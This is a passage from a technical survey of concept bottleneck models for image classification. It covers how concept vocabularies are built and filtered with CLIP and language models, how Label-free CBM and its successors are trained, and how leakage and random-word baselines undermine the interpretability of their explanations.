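Five filters then shorten the list. The table shows their effect on the initial 177 concepts for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles.

| Filter | Removes a concept if | Examples removed | Concepts left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | It has more than 30 characters | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" | 174 |
| Similarity to a class | Its similarity to any class name is above 0.85 | "a car", "vehicle", "animal", "truck driver" | 164 |
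| Similarity to other concepts | Its similarity to a concept already on the list is above 0.9 | "the ocean", "a street", "a large, muscular body" | 154 |
| Presence in the images | Its five highest CLIP scores on the training images average below 0.25 | "a mechanic", "passengers", "legs" | 147 |
| Projection | The classifier's neuron for it scores below 0.45 for agreement with CLIP | "a bed", "a coffee mug", "a wheel" | 142 |

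The two similarity filters use both CLIP's text encoder, which reflects what things look like, and a sentence encoder trained on text. The CLIP score a concept needs to count as present in the images varies by dataset, from 0.25 for CIFAR-10 to 0.28 for ImageNet, partly because CLIP gives lower scores to low-resolution pictures. The projection filter comes last because it can only run after the neurons are trained. It compares each neuron's activations with CLIP's scores on validation images, using the cubed cosine similarity mentioned earlier.

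Most of the deletions are sensible. "The ocean" duplicates "the sea", and "this is a car because it is a car" explains nothing. Others remove useful information. "A large boxy body" and "a large, muscular body" are both deleted because they resemble "a large body", although the first suits a truck and the second a horse. "Animal" is deleted because it is too close to "dog", but it could help separate the six animal classes from the four vehicle classes.

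Filtering this way also leaves out visible things that CLIP is poor at recognising, and a reader of the final list can't tell which. It removed "legs" even though legs certainly appear in CIFAR-10's thousands of photographs of horses, deer and dogs. The filter can only test whether CLIP scores the word highly on these small pictures, and CLIP evidently didn't. Similarly, the projection filter removes "a wheel" but keeps "four wheels", which gets one of the largest weights for "automobile".

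### Why accuracy is a poor guide

Oikarinen and colleagues switched off the filters one at a time, and then all together, and retrained the classifier.

| Filters | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 concepts | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 86.26% | 142 | 71.89% | 4,380 |
| Without length | 86.55% | 146 | 71.88% | 5,347 |
| Without similarity to a class | 86.74% | 148 | 71.93% | 4,671 |
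| Without similarity to other concepts | 86.42% | 151 | 70.90% | 6,515 |
| Without presence in the images | 86.41% | 147 | 71.92% | 4,478 |
| Without projection | 86.33% | 147 | 71.88% | 4,462 |
| None | 86.56% | 177 | Not trained | 9,087 |

Removing filters barely changed the accuracy. The one noticeable drop, on ImageNet without the filter for similar concepts, may have occurred because the training algorithm worked poorly with so many concepts and produced a less sparse classifier. Without any filters, the ImageNet version needed more memory than Oikarinen and colleagues had.

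Filtering the vocabulary changed the explanations. In the unfiltered CIFAR-10 model, the three largest weights for "automobile" were on "cars", "car" and "a car", and "bed" had a small positive weight. With the filters, the largest weights were on "four wheels" and "a steering wheel". The unfiltered vocabulary gave slightly higher accuracy, and the best CIFAR-10 result came from allowing concepts that resemble the class names.

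As with Discover-then-Name, the final layer uses only the concept scores, not the concept names, so a duplicate concept or the class name can help accuracy as much as a good description.

He and colleagues classified photographs of 101 dishes using a vocabulary based on 10,000 common English words, then removed every word that can describe food. Accuracy fell only from 92.8 to 86.3 per cent, even though a classifier without food words can't usefully explain why it labelled a photograph as lasagne. With a single training image per class, accuracy fell much further, from 58.6 to 29.7 per cent. Accuracy therefore seems to depend more on having relevant words when there are very few training examples, but it still doesn't test whether those words describe the image.

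Two reasonable vocabularies can give nearly the same accuracy but different explanations. Oikarinen and colleagues asked GPT-3 for a new set of ImageNet concepts and got 71.89 per cent accuracy, compared with an average of 71.95 per cent for the original set. But the two versions explained the same photographs with different concepts and weights. Very low accuracy, like the 2 per cent for ConceptNet on birds, does show that a vocabulary is unusable.

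Class names cause the same confusion inside longer phrases. Zang, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Learn Discoverable Visual Concepts*, tested prompts of the form "California Gull, which has a long, black tail". GPT-3 wrote the descriptions, and CLIP chose the bird species whose prompts best matched a photograph.

| Text for each species | Accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|
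| Name only | 63.1% |
| Name with its own descriptions | 63.5% |
| Name with randomly assigned descriptions | 62.1% |
| Descriptions only | 5.3% |

CLIP did almost as well with descriptions of other birds, so the class name accounts for nearly all of the 63.5 per cent. That figure alone does not show that CLIP recognises the tail. The result supports Label-free CBM's rule against class names, even though the rule slightly lowers accuracy.

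### Letting images select the words

To find words that CLIP can recognise, Zang and colleagues start with the captions in CC3M, the set of web images on which Rao and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoder. They use grammatical analysis to extract the objects from each caption, such as "king penguin" from a sentence about penguins walking in the snow. They then use GPT-3 to list visual features for each object. SpLiCE also draws its vocabulary from captions, but it takes the frequent words and phrases directly.

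This produces a large pool of candidates, including non-visual ones such as "popular among kids". To rank them, Zang and colleagues compare two variables for each concept c. X is CLIP's similarity between the concept and an image, and Y is 1 if the language model considers the concept relevant to the object in the caption, and 0 otherwise. The concept's score is their mutual information,

I(c) = Σ p(x, y) log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))],

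summed over the values of X and Y. It is zero if knowing one variable tells us nothing about the other.

In an invented set of 100 photographs, each CLIP similarity is either high or low. The language model marks "yellow legs" as relevant to 20 photographs, and CLIP gives the phrase a high similarity to 20. If 16 photographs are in both groups, the score is 0.24. For "nocturnal", both groups might again contain 20 photographs but share only 4. That is the overlap expected by chance, so the score is zero and the word is dropped.

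Mutual information measures dependence, though, and the two groups can be dependent without agreeing. If they had no photographs in common, the score would be 0.05, which is higher than the score for a chance overlap. A ranking by mutual information could therefore include a few words that CLIP systematically gets wrong.

For a particular task, Zang and colleagues ranked the concepts again using the class labels of the training images, giving extra weight to concepts that apply to many classes. Crowd workers who judged 100 random concepts per dataset considered 86 per cent of them visual, compared with 67 per cent for LaBo. This difference barely showed in accuracy on ImageNet, where the two methods classified 83.6 and 83.2 per cent of images correctly with 1,000 concepts each.

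On CUB, Zang and colleagues compared selecting concepts by mutual information with choosing them at random from the language model's suggestions. For correctly classified photographs, workers judged whether the most influential concepts described the image. They judged that 24 per cent did with random choice and 67 per cent with mutual information. Because the baseline was random, the experiment shows that selection helps, but not that mutual information is the best way to select.

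He and colleagues don't use a language model. Their method, V2C-CBM, combines common English words into phrases, such as an adjective and a noun ("white bear") or a relation, an adjective and a noun ("has a black head"). It then filters these phrases in two steps.

For each class, V2C-CBM searches 200,000 unlabelled photographs for those closest to the class name in CLIP's embedding space. The search needs the class names or a few example images. The method also makes cropped and rotated copies of the photographs it finds, so that small details can fill more of the picture. It then finds the five phrases closest to each image and keeps the 500 most frequent for the class. Finally, it counts the nearest phrases again on the task's training images and builds the classifier from the most frequent ones.

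For the brambling, the top phrases were "black head", "brown back" and "common bird". The first two are concise and describe visible features, but a single photograph can't show that a bird is common. CLIP learned from captions, so it may associate a word with an image because people often use that word in captions for similar images, even if it describes nothing in the picture. A word that CLIP matches frequently is therefore not necessarily visual.

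The top phrases for the polar bear, which ImageNet calls "ice bear", were "white bear", "white enclosure" and "white animal". "White bear" is practically a synonym for the class name, but it stayed in because V2C-CBM removes only phrases that contain the class name itself. "White enclosure" suggests that many of the photographs come from zoos. A language model asked to describe polar bears would be unlikely to mention an enclosure.

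With all the training images, V2C-CBM averaged 85.6 per cent accuracy across the datasets, against 85.2 per cent for LaBo. With one image per class, LaBo led by 63.0 to 57.8 per cent. LaBo gets its concepts from GPT-3, which can list a bird's black head even if the only photograph hides it. V2C-CBM chooses its concepts using the training images, so it would miss that feature.

### Words for what an encoder represents

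A word that CLIP recognizes may not capture anything important in the features under study. *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) therefore starts with those features. Its method, PCBM-ReD, trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image vectors and collects the images that activate each latent most. A multimodal model describes the visual features that identify the object in each image. A language model then condenses the descriptions into short candidate phrases and rates each from 1 to 10. It gives high ratings to phrases that describe something visible, help to distinguish the classes, and avoid shortcuts such as the background.

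PCBM-ReD then selects a set of phrases C whose text vectors can together rebuild the image vectors. For N images with vectors zᵢ, it looks for the set with the smallest value of

Σᵢ min ‖zᵢ − Σⱼ βᵢⱼ tⱼ‖²,

where the tⱼ are the vectors of the phrases in C and the minimum is over the weights βᵢⱼ. Trying every possible set would take too long, so the algorithm adds one phrase at a time, always choosing the one that reduces the error most. It skips any phrase whose vector is an exact weighted sum of those already chosen.

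This is meant to prevent repetition, but it works less well for near-synonyms. If "white belly" has the vector (1, 0) and "pale belly" has (0.99, 0.14), then an image vector of (0, 1), perhaps for a striped back, is about 7 times "pale belly" minus 7 times "white belly". Because the weights can be negative and of any size, two phrases for the same thing can rebuild an unrelated feature perfectly. PCBM-ReD limits how many phrases it can use to score an image, which makes such combinations less likely but doesn't rule them out.

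Gong and colleagues compared their candidates with concepts written by a language model and with a general list from WordNet, a dictionary database. After the same selection procedure, their own candidates gave the highest average accuracy over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CUB, and about 300 phrases gave close to the maximum accuracy. Accuracy fell when the phrases came from a different image encoder. A vocabulary that suits one encoder therefore seems to suit another less well, and a fixed list for all models does not account for this difference.

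Thirty-nine volunteers also rated the explanations. They found the features more visible in the image, and the descriptions more faithful to it, than those from a language model that had not seen the images. These ratings are better evidence than the accuracy results that the words were well chosen.

Giving shortcuts low ratings is harder to defend if the aim is to understand a model. In an example from Gong and colleagues, "white bellies" gets 8 for classifying birds and "aquatic environment" gets 3. But a classifier trained on biased photographs may rely on water, as in the Waterbirds experiment described earlier. Removing "aquatic environment" from the list makes the new classifier's explanations look better, but nobody can then learn from them that the water mattered.

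### Training a model to propose words

Methods usually use a fixed language or multimodal model to suggest concepts, then filter out the bad ones. *S²COPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) instead trains the model to suggest better concepts. It uses no class names or labels, so it can also produce a vocabulary for unlabeled images.

A multimodal model writes several descriptions of each photograph. CLIP then scores each description by how well it picks out its own photograph from a batch. If s(c, x) is the similarity between description c and image x, the score is

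R(c, x) = log [e^{s(c, x)/τ} / Σ e^{s(c, x′)/τ}],

where the sum runs over all images x′ in the batch and τ controls how sharply the score favours the best match. In an invented batch of three bird photographs with τ = 0.1, "a bird" might have a similarity of 0.30 to every photograph. Its score is log(1/3), or −1.10. "Yellow legs" might have 0.28 for its own photograph and 0.18 for the other two. Its score is −0.55, so it wins despite its lower similarity.

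For each photograph, the method pairs descriptions with very different scores. It then trains the multimodal model with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the higher-scoring description relative to the lower-scoring one while keeping the model close to its previous version. Xiang and colleagues repeat this for ten rounds. When they rewarded only similarity to the photograph and ignored the rest of the batch, the model produced generic phrases.

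The model was trained on photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist, then used without further training to write vocabularies for other datasets. The table shows the accuracy of linear classifiers built on the phrases.

| Vocabulary | CUB (birds) | Galaxy10 (galaxies) | HAM10000 (skin lesions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | 64.6% | 53.4% | 71.0% |
| Multimodal model before training | 74.8% | 54.1% | 65.3% |
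| S²COPE | 85.1% | 66.5% | 79.3% |

The training score R rewards anything that singles out a photograph, and it does not penalise species names, which would do this very well. It also favours phrases that CLIP responds to, even if people would find them odd. Human judgments partly address this concern. Ten volunteers compared descriptions of 39 images from before and after training, and on average they found the later ones more informative 96 per cent of the time.

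In a collection of about 30,000 photographs of skin lesions, coloured calibration patches often appear beside benign lesions, so a classifier may learn the shortcut that a patch means "benign". S²COPE's phrases included "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch", although nobody had told the model to look for patches. Xiang and colleagues used such phrases to find and remove affected training images, and 95.5 per cent of the removed images contained patches.

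Xiang and colleagues then added patches to photographs of malignant lesions that the classifier had previously got right. The original classifier got 74.9 per cent of them wrong, and the retrained one 59.9 per cent. Removing the images therefore fixed only part of the problem, and the error rate was still dangerous. The vocabulary made the shortcut visible, but someone still had to recognise it as one, and the researchers used labels for the patches to decide which groups of phrases to act on.

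### Synonyms and levels of detail

All these methods produce flat lists, in which "outdoor", "tennis court" and "joyful" are separate entries. *Organizing Unstructured Image Collections using Natural Language* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) arranges words under headings such as location, activity and mood. Its system, X-Cluster, first captions every image. A language model reads the captions together, proposes headings, merges those that overlap and discards irrelevant ones such as "high resolution". X-Cluster then captions each image again for each heading and sorts the images into named groups at three levels of detail, which for cuisine could be "European", "Mediterranean" and "Italian".

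Captions were a much better starting point than single words. When Liu and colleagues replaced captions with ten WordNet tags per image, the share of human annotators' headings that the system found fell by 32 percentage points. A tag such as "grass" carries little of the context in a caption, which may describe people playing tennis on the grass.

A vocabulary with several levels lets users choose the detail a task needs. In a flat list, filters based on text similarity tend to treat terms that differ in detail as duplicates, as with the two kinds of "large body". A naming method may also choose "Italian" when a neuron responds to all Mediterranean food, or the reverse, and a list with only one of these words would hide the mistake.

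Synonyms also make vocabularies hard to evaluate. Liu and colleagues compared X-Cluster with a version of CLIP that was given the correct headings and group names. The two sorted the images about equally well, with 59.9 per cent accuracy for X-Cluster and 58.1 per cent for CLIP. But X-Cluster's names scored 60.5 per cent for similarity in meaning to the correct ones, against 74.2 per cent for CLIP. Part of this gap comes from words such as "joyful", "happy" and "cheerful", which could all describe the same mood.

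X-Cluster describes a collection of images, so it can show what a model's training images or outputs have in common, but not what the model's neurons represent. Liu and colleagues applied it to 1,800 portraits that two image generators had produced of people in nine occupations. It found that DALL-E 3 tended to give chief executives dark hair, while SDXL tended to give them grey hair. Checking only for well-known biases such as gender and race would have missed this. In a user study, 54 participants agreed with X-Cluster about the direction of a bias 72 per cent of the time. An analyst could add terms like "grey hair" to the vocabulary of a method like CLIP-Dissect, which would then test whether any neuron responds to them.

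### Properties without a name

Some visual properties have no convenient name. Oikarinen and colleagues found errors in their ImageNet model where the vocabulary lacked a concept that would separate two classes. For example, the model mistook a barn spider for a European garden spider. Telling two species of snake apart may depend on fine patterns that are hard to put into words. The researchers note that adding concepts could often fix such errors, but this requires retraining the classifier and finding a phrase that readers understand and CLIP can match to the right images.

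Generating the words from images helps only if the model describing the images has suitable terms. Gong and colleagues found that general multimodal models may lack the terminology for skin tumours. In their examples of four skin conditions, two had the same leading concept, "mix of brown, black, gray colors". A dermatologist would probably want to know which pattern of colours separated the two conditions, but the vocabulary had no phrase for it.

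## Training a classifier to decide through named concepts

A bottleneck model needs a way to score every concept in its vocabulary on every image, which the original models learned from human labels. Post-hoc CBM (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) scores the features of an already trained network, called the backbone, with concept activation vectors, so it needs only example images for each concept. It can also use CLIP's text vectors without example images, but Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this works only if the backbone is CLIP's own image encoder. LaBo also scores its concepts with CLIP. Label-free CBM works with any backbone and needs no concept labels.

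### Training a concept layer to agree with CLIP

Label-free CBM leaves the backbone unchanged and adds a layer with one neuron per concept. If f(x) is the backbone's feature vector for image x, the concept scores are

f_c(x) = W_c f(x).

The rows of the matrix W_c are directions in the backbone's feature space, and they start out random. To train them, Oikarinen and colleagues run all the training images through both CLIP and the backbone. For concept i, CLIP produces a list P_i of its similarity to each image, and the new layer produces a list q_i of its scores for the same images. Training adjusts W_c to increase the agreement between the two lists,

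sim(q_i, P_i) = (q̄_i³ · P̄_i³) / (‖q̄_i³‖ ‖P̄_i³‖).

The bars mean that each list is shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each entry is then cubed, and the formula takes the cosine of the two cubed lists, hence the name cos-cubed. Label-free CBM adjusts a neuron to fit a given word, unlike CLIP-Dissect, which searches for the word that best fits a given neuron.

Cubing matters because most images don't show the concept. Suppose one photograph is clearly striped and lies 3 standard deviations above the mean in both lists, while 1,000 others happen to lie 0.5 standard deviations above it in both. Without cubing, the striped photograph adds 3 × 3 = 9 to the numerator and the others add 250 in total. With cubing, it adds 27 × 27 = 729 and the others add about 16. Squaring would also favour extreme values, but it would treat an image far below the mean like one far above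 it.

SoftWPMI, CLIP-Dissect's preferred measure, can't be used for training by gradient descent because it isn't differentiable. Cos-cubed is fairly close to SoftWPMI in how accurately it names neurons. On the ResNet-50 test described earlier, it named 87 per cent of the output neurons correctly, about eight percentage points below SoftWPMI.

Because CLIP supplies the targets, the concept layer also learns CLIP's mistakes. For specialised data such as medical images, Oikarinen and colleagues recommend methods that use human concept labels where these exist.

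### A prediction as a sum

The final layer scores each class as a weighted sum of the concept scores plus a constant. A penalty on the size of the weights, almost entirely L1, sets most of them to zero. Oikarinen and colleagues choose the penalty's strength so that each class keeps 25 to 35 non-zero weights. On ImageNet, that is about 0.7 per cent of the 4,505 concepts.

They also rescale the concept scores, so that a score of 2 means two standard deviations above the average image. A concept's contribution to a class is its weight for that class multiplied by its score. In their ImageNet model, "citrus fruit" has a large weight for both "orange" and "lemon". The concepts for orange colours favour "orange", while those for yellow colours and limes favour "lemon". The invented numbers below show how such a model might classify a photograph of an orange.

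| Concept | Score | Weight for "orange" | Contribution | Weight for "lemon" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| citrus fruit | 3.0 | 0.8 | 2.40 | 0.8 | 2.40 |
| an orange colour | 2.5 | 0.6 | 1.50 | 0 | 0 |
| a yellow colour | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| limes | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.12 |
| Total | | | 3.90 | | 2.58 |

"Citrus fruit" contributes most to the total for "orange", but it adds the same amount to "lemon", so the choice between them depends on colour. If a user sets the score for "an orange colour" to zero, the total for "orange" falls to 2.40 and the model predicts "lemon".

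In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) break down a real prediction from Label-free CBM in the same way. For a photograph of a bridegroom, "a wedding" contributed 4.34, "waiting at the altar" 0.55 and "groom" 0.35, and the other 4,520 concepts added up to zero. The model was right, but it gave the class a probability of only 13.5 per cent. Readers also can't tell from an explanation dominated by "a wedding" how the model distinguishes a bridegroom from other things at a wedding.

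### Accuracy and user ratings

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The standard networks use the backbone's features directly, and the sparse ones, like Label-free CBM, have 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 88.80 | 70.10 | 76.70 | 48.56 | 76.13 |
| Standard network, sparse final layer | 82.96 | 58.34 | 75.96 | 38.46 | 74.35 |
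| Post-hoc CBM, concept activation vectors | 70.50 | 43.20 | 59.60 | – | – |
| Post-hoc CBM, CLIP text vectors | 84.50 | 56.00 | – | – | – |
| Label-free CBM | 86.40 | 65.13 | 74.31 | 43.68 | 71.95 |
| Label-free CBM, dense final layer | 87.50 | 67.93 | 74.25 | 48.25 | 74.09 |

Label-free CBM was the first bottleneck model to scale to ImageNet, where its accuracy was about four percentage points below the standard network's and about two below the sparse network's. On CIFAR-100 it beat the sparse network by almost seven points. The sparse network can use only about 30 of the backbone's features for each class, whereas each concept score in Label-free CBM combines all of them, so this gain doesn't show that naming the concepts improved the classifier.

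Removing the sparsity penalty raised accuracy on four of the five datasets but made the explanations nearly useless. In Oikarinen and colleagues' example, the ten largest contributions accounted for almost none of the decision.

They also asked crowd workers to rate how well each concept neuron's name matched the ten images that activated it most. Three people rated each of the 4,505 neurons in the ImageNet model on a five-point scale. The average was 3.91, compared with 3.65 for backbone neurons labelled by CLIP-Dissect. Four of the researchers repeated the test on a sample without knowing which model each neuron came from. Their ratings were lower, but the concept neurons again scored higher, at 3.66 compared with 3.30. The comparison somewhat favours Label-free CBM, because its filter had already removed the neurons that matched their names worst, while the backbone's neurons were all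 included.

In another test, workers saw two explanations of the same correct prediction, each listing its five most influential concepts, and chose the more reasonable one. About 65 per cent of the ratings favoured Label-free CBM over each standard network. After Oikarinen and colleagues excluded workers who had contradicted themselves, the share rose to 74 per cent against the dense network and 79 per cent against the sparse one.

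Workers did not prefer the sparse version of Label-free CBM to the dense one. The two versions often had similar top five concepts, but these accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of a decision in the sparse model and only a few per cent in the dense one. The workers couldn't see these percentages, so people may find a list of concepts reasonable even if it explains hardly any of the prediction.

### Errors and manual edits

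Oikarinen and colleagues sorted the ImageNet model's mistakes by their cause:

- **The label is wrong or ambiguous.** The model may have been right, so there is nothing to fix.
- **The vocabulary lacks a necessary concept,** as with the two spiders in the previous section.
- **A concept score is wrong.** The model gave "a hat" a score of 2.70 on a photograph of a strainer and predicted "poke bonnet", a type of hat. When the researchers set the score to zero, the prediction changed to "strainer".
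- **A final weight is wrong.** The concept scores look correct, but the model combines them badly.

Correcting a final weight can fix many images, while correcting a concept score fixes only one. To correct a weight, the researchers picked a misclassified image and a concept that scored highly on it and suited the true class better than the predicted one. For a grasshopper that the model had called a cricket, they used "a green color". For a hamper that it had called a shopping basket, they used "made of rope or string", because hampers are more often woven. They then added an amount Δw to the concept's weight for the true class and subtracted the same amount from its weight for the predicted class.

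If the concept's score is a, this moves the two class scores 2aΔw closer together. To overcome the wrong class's lead d and finish ahead by a margin b, the edit needs

Δw = (d + b) / 2a.

With a lead of 0.6, a margin of 0.2 and a concept score of 2, Δw is 0.2.

Five such edits corrected 38 predictions on ImageNet's validation images and made 17 correct ones wrong, raising overall accuracy from 71.98 to 72.02 per cent. The edits changed only 10 of the 4.5 million weights, and accuracy on the 500 images in the ten affected classes rose by 4.2 points. But the researchers seem to have kept these five edits because they helped on the validation images, so the gain on new images would probably be smaller. The experiment is evidence that a person can find and repair a specific fault, but weaker evidence that manual editing makes a classifier much more accurate.

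### How meaningless scores can carry the class

An edit like this makes sense only if the score for "made of rope or string" measures rope and string. A concept score can also carry information about the class that is unrelated to the concept's name, which researchers call leakage.

Suppose a backbone has two features, u and v, with values (1, 0) for a woodpecker and (0, 1) for a duck. Someone adds two concept neurons with arbitrary weights and calls them "pizza" and "violin".

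| Photograph | "pizza" = u + 2v | "violin" = 2u + v | "violin" − "pizza" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodpecker | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Duck | 2 | 1 | −1 |

A final layer that subtracts "pizza" from "violin" classifies both birds correctly, but the explanation would be that a bird is a woodpecker because it has a violin and no pizza. The layer can also recover the original features, since u = (2 × violin − pizza)/3.

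The same can happen in a real network. The class scores are W_F W_c f(x), where W_F contains the final layer's weights. If W_c has at least as many independent rows as the backbone has features, some choice of W_F reproduces any linear classifier on those features, regardless of the concepts' names. Label-free CBM's ImageNet model has 4,505 concepts and ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so a dense final layer could in principle copy the original network's, although the sparsity penalty makes this much harder.

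Leakage can also occur when the concept scores predict every label correctly. For example, a dataset might contain equal numbers of hawks, parrots, ducks and sparrows, where only hawks and parrots have hooked beaks. A model might score "hooked beak" at 0.95 for hawks, 0.85 for parrots and 0.05 for the other two. With a threshold of 0.5, these scores give the correct label for every bird. But the final layer can use the 0.1 difference to tell hawks from parrots, even though the "hooked beak" label is the same for both.

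*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a more dangerous case, in which a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the concepts. Training may lead the model to encode hints about the spread in the score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also change the hidden information and could get a recommendation that makes no medical sense.

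### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure how much more a concept score reveals about the class than the true concept label does. For concept i, their concepts-task leakage score is

CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y)),

where ĉ_i is the model's concept score, c_i the true label, y the class, I the mutual information and H the entropy, which measures uncertainty. In the bird example, the class has 2 bits of entropy. The true label divides the four birds into two pairs and so provides 1 bit, while the leaky score provides 1.5. CTL is therefore (1.5 − 1)/2 = 0.25. A companion measure, interconcept leakage, makes the same kind of comparison for the information that one concept's score carries about another's.

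Ordinary accuracy may not reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on synthetic images of simple shapes, and both scored nearly 100 per cent on concepts and on the task. When the researchers replaced all the predicted concepts with the correct ones, one model did as well as a final layer trained on the correct concepts from the start. The other scored 67 percentage points lower, because its final layer depended on details of the predicted scores that the correct concepts did not contain. Both leakage measures were higher for this model.

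Across eight test settings, the correlation between CTL and this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. It was 0.72 on bird photographs and 0.49 on skin lesions. Giving concept accuracy more weight in training reduced leakage but did not eliminate it. Models that passed only yes-or-no concepts to a separately trained final layer showed almost no leakage.

In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) propose another measure based on information theory, which they tested mainly on synthetic data. They found that its stability depends on the classifier used to estimate the information. CTL also requires true concept labels, which Label-free CBM is designed to do without, so models of this kind need a different check.

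### Random words and a cap on concepts

One such check is to replace the vocabulary with random words. De Santis and colleagues report that Yan, Wang and colleagues did this in 2023 and found that random words could match the accuracy of concepts from people or language models. This happens when the final layer is dense and there are at least about half as many concepts as backbone features.

Srivastava, Yan and Weng responded in 2024 with the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of non-zero weights per class in the final layer. They introduced it with a bottleneck model called VLG-CBM and proposed comparing models at the same NEC, because a final layer with only a few non-zero weights per class is much less able to reconstruct the backbone's features. The published version of Label-free CBM has an NEC of 25 to 35.

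A cap on NEC is restrictive when there are few classes. With three classes and an NEC of 5, the model can use at most 15 concepts in total, even if one class includes very different images. De Santis and colleagues instead measure the number of contributing concepts (NCC), which is the fewest concepts whose absolute contributions cover a given share of the total, normally 95 per cent. They average this count over all images and classes. In the bridegroom example, the three listed contributions add up to 5.24. The first two cover 93 per cent and all three cover 100, so the count is 3, assuming that the remaining contributions are zero and don't merely cancel out.

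The same conflict between accuracy and meaning appears in EZPC, which uses Label-free CBM's vocabularies to explain CLIP's own classifications. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method. EZPC multiplies both the image vector v and the class-name vector t by a matrix A, whose columns start out as the text vectors of the concepts, and takes the inner product of the results as the class score. One training term keeps A close to these text vectors, and another makes the new class scores match CLIP's. When Ozdemir and colleagues put 100 times more weight on the second term, accuracy on the training classes rose from 69.9 to 70.6 per cent, but unrelated concepts appeared in the explanations. This is unsurprising because the class score, vAAᵀt, equals CLIP's score whenever AAᵀ is the identity matrix, and many matrices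 with meaningless columns satisfy this condition.

### Tying concepts to parts of the image

A sparse final layer limits how much leaked information a classifier can use, but it doesn't ensure that a concept score responds to the concept. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes a study in which bottleneck models still output a value for a concept after researchers masked the part of the image showing it.

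VLG-CBM tries to fix this with GroundingDINO, an object detector that searches an image for whatever a text describes. A language model suggests concepts for each class, the detector looks for them in the training images, and the concept layer learns from the detector's results rather than from CLIP's similarities.

To save computation, however, VLG-CBM looks for a concept only in images of the class for which the language model suggested it. If "red head" is checked only on woodpeckers, every positive example is a woodpecker, so learning the concept is almost the same as learning the class. De Santis and colleagues tested this on birds by replacing the concepts with phrases such as "bird pizza". VLG-CBM still came close to the original network's accuracy with only one or two contributing concepts per prediction. Limiting the number of concepts could not prevent this, because a single concept's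 score was enough to identify the class.

Searching for every concept in every image lowered accuracy for both real and random concepts. Accuracy was slightly higher with the real concepts when the model could use only a few. The leak therefore came from how VLG-CBM selected the images, not from using a detector. However, this exhaustive search would have taken about 300 days of GPU time on ImageNet.

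Even the corrected version often failed to learn its concepts. De Santis and colleagues measured how often an image with a concept scored higher for it than an image without it, where guessing gives 50 per cent. The average on birds was 62 per cent, and the worst tenth of the concepts averaged 46 per cent. For a photograph of a great grey shrike, the third-largest contribution came from "NOT large black spider", which is true of the bird but hardly explains the classification.

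### Building the vocabulary from the model's own concepts

De Santis and colleagues argue that much of the problem comes from choosing the vocabulary in advance, since a language model may suggest concepts that the backbone can't recognise or that do little to separate the classes. For skin lesions, its suggestions included "warm to the touch". Their method, M-CBM (Mechanistic CBM), therefore starts from concepts the backbone has already learned.

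M-CBM trains a sparse autoencoder on the backbone's features and removes latents that are almost never active. For each remaining latent, GPT-4.1, a multimodal language model, proposes a name based on ten images that activate the latent and ten that don't. M-CBM merges names with nearly identical meanings.

Discover-then-Name uses the latents as the bottleneck. De Santis and colleagues instead treat a latent's name as only a hypothesis about it, so they train a new concept layer to match the names. For each concept, GPT-4.1 labels whether it is present in about 1,000 images, half of which activate the latent, and the concept layer is trained on these labels. They then train a sparse final layer, as in Label-free CBM. Labelling cost about $370 for the 2,648 ImageNet concepts.

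The table shows accuracy in per cent, both with an average of five contributing concepts and averaged over six caps on that number, from 5 to 30. VLG-CBM is the corrected version, and Discover-then-Name uses its larger CLIP backbone.

| Model | Birds, 5 | Birds, average | Skin lesions, 5 | Skin lesions, average | ImageNet, 5 | ImageNet, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | 58.1 | 71.1 | 61.4 | 67.6 | 62.2 | 69.1 |
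| Discover-then-Name | 48.1 | 66.2 | 43.9 | 56.1 | 60.2 | 70.0 |
| VLG-CBM | 69.1 | 72.3 | 64.6 | 72.6 | – | – |
| M-CBM | 73.7 | 74.2 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 72.2 | 73.6 |

The original networks, which have no bottleneck, scored 76.7 per cent on birds, 79.4 on skin lesions and 76.2 on ImageNet. With about five concepts per prediction, the best model in this 2026 comparison scored three to seven percentage points lower than the original networks, and Label-free CBM scored 14 to 19 points lower. Label-free CBM's published accuracy on ImageNet was almost ten points higher than its accuracy with five concepts in this comparison.

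The figures for five concepts are more informative than the averages, which include settings where the names hardly mattered. On birds, M-CBM with real concepts beat M-CBM with random words when it used three to five concepts, but the two did about equally well with ten or more. Even under a strict cap, the random-word models did far better than chance, and De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that limiting the number of concepts does not eliminate leakage.

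The comparison also doesn't show that M-CBM's advantage comes from using the backbone's own concepts, because the methods learn from different models. M-CBM uses GPT-4.1's answers, Label-free CBM uses CLIP and VLG-CBM uses an object detector. When De Santis and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with InternVL3.5, an open model, M-CBM's accuracy with five concepts on ImageNet fell from 72.2 to 56.8 per cent, below Label-free CBM's. InternVL3.5 gave many latents similar, generic names, so only 1,768 concepts remained after merging. M-CBM kept its lead on birds and skin lesions. A fairer test of where the concepts should come from would have GPT-4.1 label images in the same way for a vocabulary written by a language model.

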